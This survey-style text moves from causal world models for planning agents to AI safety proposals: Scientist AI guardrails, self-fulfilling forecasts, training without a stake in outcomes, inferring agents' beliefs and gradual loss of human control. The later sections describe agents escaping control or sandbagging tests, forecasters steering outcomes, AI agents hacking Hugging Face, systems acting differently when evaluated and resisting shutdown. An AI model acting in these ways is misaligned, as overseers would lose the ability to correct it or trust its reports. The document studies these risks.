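*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a simulator works better if it represents which variables influence which. It used seven artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, in which each variable depends on a few others one step earlier. The training data covered 10,000 steps, and in about half of them a program set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, as in a randomised trial.

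The causal model had a separate small network for each variable and learned which other variables to feed into it. Three other models predicted the whole next state from the whole present state and the action. A planner used each model to simulate six possible actions over three steps, rejected those that looked unsafe, and picked the most useful of the rest. A score of 0 means the planner chose unsafe actions as rarely as a planner with the true equations, and a score of 1 means it chose them as often as a planner that ignored the effects of actions.

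| Test | Causal model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, setting one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, setting two at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, setting one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, setting two at once | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The first difference is small enough to be chance. The second is clearer. The training data never included actions that set two variables at once, but the causal model can predict the effect of such actions by combining mechanisms it learned separately. It also needed less data. On the three systems where Madapathi varied the amount, the causal model's three-step predictions after 2,000 steps of training were more accurate than any competitor's after 10,000.

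These results support the weakest sense of "required", in which causal structure makes success cheaper. Other results in the same study limit even that claim:

- When the causal model used codes that it had learned for itself instead of the observed variables, its score on the first test was 0.68, worse than any competitor's. Setting the third variable is not the same as setting the third code. Its one-step prediction error had given little warning of this.
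- Training on what would have happened under a different action didn't help the competitors. It helped the main causal model only in the 20-variable systems.
- With that extra training, a version that connected every code to every other scored 0.20 on the first test, the best result of any model. So a planner could do well there without knowing which arrows were missing.
- Giving the causal model the true graph barely improved its score on the first test, from 0.25 to 0.24, because it had already found that graph.

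Given the last result, the remaining errors can't come from a wrong graph. They also can't come from search, because the planner simulated all six actions. Madapathi attributes them to noisy measurements, which made it harder to learn the exact strength of each influence and to know the system's starting state.

These artificial systems fit the causal model's assumptions closely, so the model may do less well elsewhere. But the random actions removed confounding, and causal knowledge should help most when there is confounding. Song and Cai varied the strength of a hidden common cause in another artificial system. As they increased it from zero to full strength, the average squared error of a model trained on observations rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

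Song and Cai then tested language-model agents and found much less benefit from the graph alone. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent without a world model completed 56 of 134 tasks, and one with the true causal graph completed 57. An agent that used patterns from past sequences of events completed 50. Song and Cai report 49.55% for their full method, which uses the graph to check each action's prerequisites and likely effects. No single run of 134 tasks can produce that figure, since 66 successes would be 49.25% and 67 would be 50%. They don't explain the discrepancy.

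In simulated customer service for an online shop, the true graph raised the success rate from 38% to 52%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 21 tasks, in which case the graph led to three more successes.

### Separating causal knowledge from other abilities

An agent may have the right causal knowledge and not use it. In another customer-service test, Song and Cai gave agents the true causal graph, and the agents succeeded 45% of the time. Highlighting the current goal raised their success rate to 75% with the same graph, so many of the earlier failures came from how the agents used the information they had.

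Watching an agent fail usually isn't enough to find the reason. Suppose a delivery program always takes the same route, which is ten minutes slower than the best one. Its map may be wrong, or its search may be so limited that it would miss the faster route even on a perfect map. Its journeys could be identical in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this problem can arise however many journeys someone records. They divide an agent's total loss into the part that would remain with a perfect world model and the part that its actual model adds. In the delivery example, any method that estimates the first part from the journeys alone must be off by at least five minutes on average in one of the two cases. The second part can be negative, because a wrong map may happen to lead a poor planner to a good route.

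Researchers can tell whether an agent's error comes from its map or its search by intervening on the agent. If they give a delivery program a perfect map and it still takes a slow route, the error is in its search.

Zhu and colleagues also propose that an agent should follow its world model only when the predicted advantage exceeds the world model's likely error. They tested this with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on three sets of tasks that involve calling software tools. The language model succeeded 63% of the time on average without a world model, 51% when it always followed one, and 92% when it used their rule. The entire drop to 51% came from one set of tasks, where always following the world model cut success from 69% to 23%.

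An agent may also lack causal knowledge because it has explored poorly. Wang and colleagues trained simulators on 5% of the usual data for two tasks, then added the results of new actions to the training data. Planning improved more when they tried actions that the simulator wrongly favoured than when they made equally large random changes to the recorded actions. Both methods used the same number of new trials, so the difference came from choosing more informative ones.

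### What success reveals

An earlier version of Madapathi's study reported that a causal model had committed safety violations at one thirty-sixth the rate of a competitor. Madapathi later found that this model had learned an empty graph, in which no variable influenced any other, and withdrew the claim. In the original test, every action directly set either the variable that had to stay safe or the one that had to reach a goal, so a model could pass just by predicting that a variable set to 2 would equal 2.

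The competitor failed because the unsafe values were higher than any action in its training data. When Madapathi moved those values inside that range, the competitor's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. So neither the success nor the failure had much to do with causal structure.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a harder test of learning by acting. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal. People can solve all of them. At release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

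These scores come from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model carries forward as it plays. Because the trained model was the same in both tests, most of its failures on the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already found out, not from an inability to work out the rules. The very low scores in March are harder to interpret, because an agent could fail by exploring badly, forgetting what it had tried, drawing the wrong conclusion or planning poorly.

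A high score shows that an agent can learn enough about the effects of its actions to reach a goal in an unfamiliar game, but it doesn't show what else the agent knows. Suppose pushing a block onto a red tile lights a lamp and opens a door. An agent can win by learning that pushing the block there opens the door, without knowing whether the tile opens the door directly or through the lamp.

An agent can win without working out what would have happened if it had moved differently. A researcher could test whether the agent knows how the door works by disconnecting the lamp, telling the agent, and giving it one attempt to choose between pushing the block and taking another route.

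## Predictors, agents and long-term control of advanced AI

Disconnecting a lamp in a game to see what an agent does next carries little risk. Testing an agent that could escape its operators' control is more dangerous, so some researchers want to build powerful systems that don't pursue outcomes. The best-known proposal is *Scientist AI*, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The system would predict and explain, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

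### A causal model without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, favouring short theories that fit it well. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over these theories. If two theories are equally plausible and only one predicts that an action will cause a disaster, the system reports a 50% chance of disaster instead of picking one theory.

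"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI system can threaten human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. On this view, a causal model isn't dangerous by itself. The Scientist AI it proposes would have no goals, and its only affordance would be to answer questions with probabilities.

However, goals and affordances are easy to add. Someone could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would turn the system into an agent. Nobody could use a table of eclipse dates this way, because it doesn't describe the effects of actions. So a causal model makes a predictor easier to misuse, even if the model does nothing on its own.

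The proposal also depends on causal knowledge for safety. One intended use is as a *guardrail*, which estimates how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Because the estimate concerns the effect of an intervention, a system that had learned only which events usually follow others could get it badly wrong.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio accepted that the world is demanding agents, and suggested using the predictor in the short term to improve the guardrails around them. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that the system was still being built. The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical flaws. Bengio's group says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the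 agent it checks, so a predictor that fell behind commercial agents couldn't guard them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any guardrail program that labels agents safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one possible agent. This agent runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts, so it behaves safely if it is labeled unsafe. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a guardrail that never approves an unsafe agent but blocks some harmless ones.

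### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. When a forecast changes the probability of the event it forecasts, researchers call this *performative prediction*.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of suffering a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted AI system publishes a forecast below 50%, depositors relax and the chance falls to 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. The forecast can be scored by its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0:

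| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

The forecast of 20% was right until someone published it. A published forecast q stays right only if

q = P(run | do(publish q))

Both 5% and 95% meet this condition, and they have the same average error. So an accuracy score can't determine which one the system gives, although one of them almost certainly ruins the bank.

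In other cases, accuracy favours the worse outcome. Suppose a weaker bank has a 10% chance of a run after a reassuring forecast and a 99% chance after an alarming one. The average squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.0099 for one of 99%. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore score best by predicting the run and thereby causing it, even if it had no goal of making the bank fail.

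The 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the first bank, this gives a single answer, 20%, but that answer becomes wrong if people read it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead have the predictor treat each possible published forecast as an intervention. Separate software then chooses between the self-consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit. For example, if the rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, the software would publish 5%.

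Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a third bank has an 80% chance of a run, but the government will rescue it if the forecast reaches 50%, which cuts the chance to 5%. Bengio and colleagues say the software can then choose the forecast that is closest to self-consistent. If forecasts are whole percentages, that forecast is 49%, which is 31 points too low and leaves the bank with an 80% chance of a run. A forecast of 50% would be 45 points too high but would probably save the bank. Software that published 50% in order to save the bank would be steering the outcome with a forecast it expected to be wrong.

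Even with a predictor that has no goals, someone has to decide which outcomes the published forecasts should bring about. The proposal moves that decision out of the predictor and into rules that people can inspect.

### Training without a stake in the result

The 2026 paper also shows how a forecaster could steer outcomes while giving only accurate forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right along a line, and its chance of moving right equals the forecaster's published probability, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. Suppose the forecaster says 75% whenever the marker is to the left of position 10, and 25% whenever it is to the right. Starting from 0, the marker reaches 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stays nearby.

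Bengio and colleagues propose *consequence-invariant training* to prevent this. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing in its training may reward it for what its answers cause. Developers may not even choose between versions by checking how their published forecasts turned out. The records also separate claims from facts. If a columnist writes that a bank is unsound, the system records that she wrote it and has to estimate whether the bank is sound. This is meant to let the system explain what people say without adopting their goals.

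Formally, the requirement is that swapping equally likely futures must make no difference to training. For the marker, left and right are mirror images. A predictor with the same symmetry that gives a 75% chance of moving right at position 5 must give a 75% chance of moving left at position −5, which pushes the marker away from 10. It therefore can't steer the marker to 10 from both sides, though it could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. Because the requirement applies to the training process, a trained predictor might still break the symmetry through its errors.

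Even if training gives forecasters no incentive to cause the events they predict, customers could bring that incentive back by continuing to buy from whichever forecaster has the best record. The market would then favour forecasters that make their own predictions come true.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how well they happen to fit the training target. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

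The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

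They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one shared mistake, such as failing to recognise one kind of manipulation, could produce all 10,000 errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, calls the danger "extremely small" under the stated conditions. The paper concedes that nobody has yet shown that R is small for any specific scenario.

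The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents people build on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but says it needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Reading an agent's beliefs

If people build agents anyway, they might oversee them by recovering the agents' models of the world. The theorems about robust agents and agents with many goals show that this is possible in principle. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. An overseer who reconstructed the map from the drone's choices could find the mistake before the drone landed in traffic.

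But as Levine also points out, the same drone could deliver a pizza or a bomb. A correct map doesn't show which it will deliver, and the recovery theorems assume that the observer already knows what the agent is trying to achieve. A drone that deliberately flew badly during tests would look like one with a bad map. Even an accurate model of a complex agent's world might be too large for anyone to check.

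Overseers can use other evidence, such as transcripts of an AI's reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, hundreds of agents had adopted this goal from another agent, not from a person. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' readable reasoning, but he warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

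### What past behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent in familiar conditions may not show what it will do in new ones, even if it has always chosen well. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out how much an observer can conclude by assuming only that the agent is competent.

Suppose an AI system chooses crops for a district where farmers irrigate 60% of the fields. On those fields, crop A succeeds 90% of the time and crop B 30%, and the system always plants A. A new canal then irrigates every field, and the system has to choose one crop for the whole district.

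On the fields that farmers already irrigated, A is ahead by 60 percentage points. Nobody has seen how either crop does on the other fields with irrigation. Farmers may have left them dry because the soil is different, so A's lead there could be anything from −100 to +100 points. Its average lead across the district is therefore between

- 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4 points
- 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76 points

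The system might believe that B is now better, which would be consistent with its record. If farmers had already irrigated 70% of the fields, A's lead would be between 12 and 72 points, so an observer could rule out B. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can show that at least one action would be worse than another.

These limits are provably tight, so an observer can't narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. The limits widen if the agent makes mistakes or has misunderstood its goal. Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow them. For example, if the system were given the information that farmers had drawn lots to decide which fields to irrigate, it would predict that A leads by about 60 points everywhere.

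This is consistent with the recovery theorems, which use an agent's choices under many different changes. The district could irrigate a few dry fields and see what the system plants there. But overseers can't safely run the equivalent test for the questions that worry them most, such as whether a system that could prevent its own shutdown would allow it. They could simulate the situation, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

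### How people could lose control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call *gradual disempowerment*. Levine describes two trends behind it. First, competition pushes people to delegate decisions to technology they don't understand. A firm with a profitable trading program may outcompete one that uses human traders, even if nobody can explain why the program makes money. Second, companies, governments and armies serve human interests partly because they consist of people. If AI agents replace those people, the institutions' goals may drift.

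Levine writes that the first trend erodes people's understanding of the world, and hence their power over it. But people can lose several different abilities, and they don't always lose them together. Suppose a town hands its water supply to an AI system:

- The engineers may be unable to foresee the reservoir's level next month. They can still keep it within safe limits if they can watch it and know which valve lowers it.
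- They may receive excellent forecasts from the system but no longer know what the valves do. They can then see a shortage coming without knowing how to prevent it.
- They may know exactly which valve to open but have no way to open it, because the system controls the valves or because the town can't afford to stop using it.

A trustworthy predictor could help with the first two problems. Solving the third requires legal authority, working manual controls and enough money to survive a shutdown. Delegation doesn't have to cause any of these losses. People have always relied on technology they don't understand, as a sailor relies on a rudder. The second trend is harder to dismiss, because once no employees are left who could refuse orders, an owner who can still give them may be the only person whose wishes matter.

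Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argued in 2023 that it isn't enough for AI systems to do what people intend, because the systems can change those intentions. A town's residents might follow an AI system's advice every year and agree each time to retire a few more engineers, until nobody could run the pumps by hand. Every decision would match what they wanted at the time. Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement that AI systems preserve people's long-term agency.

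A strict version of this could stop people from making reasonable trade-offs, such as closing an old pumping station to pay for a hospital. Mitelut and colleagues also expect AI systems to increasingly take over judging whether people are losing agency. The residents would then depend on a system's forecast of how much control they will have left, and might lack the knowledge to check it. They could test part of it by running the pumps without the system for one day a year.
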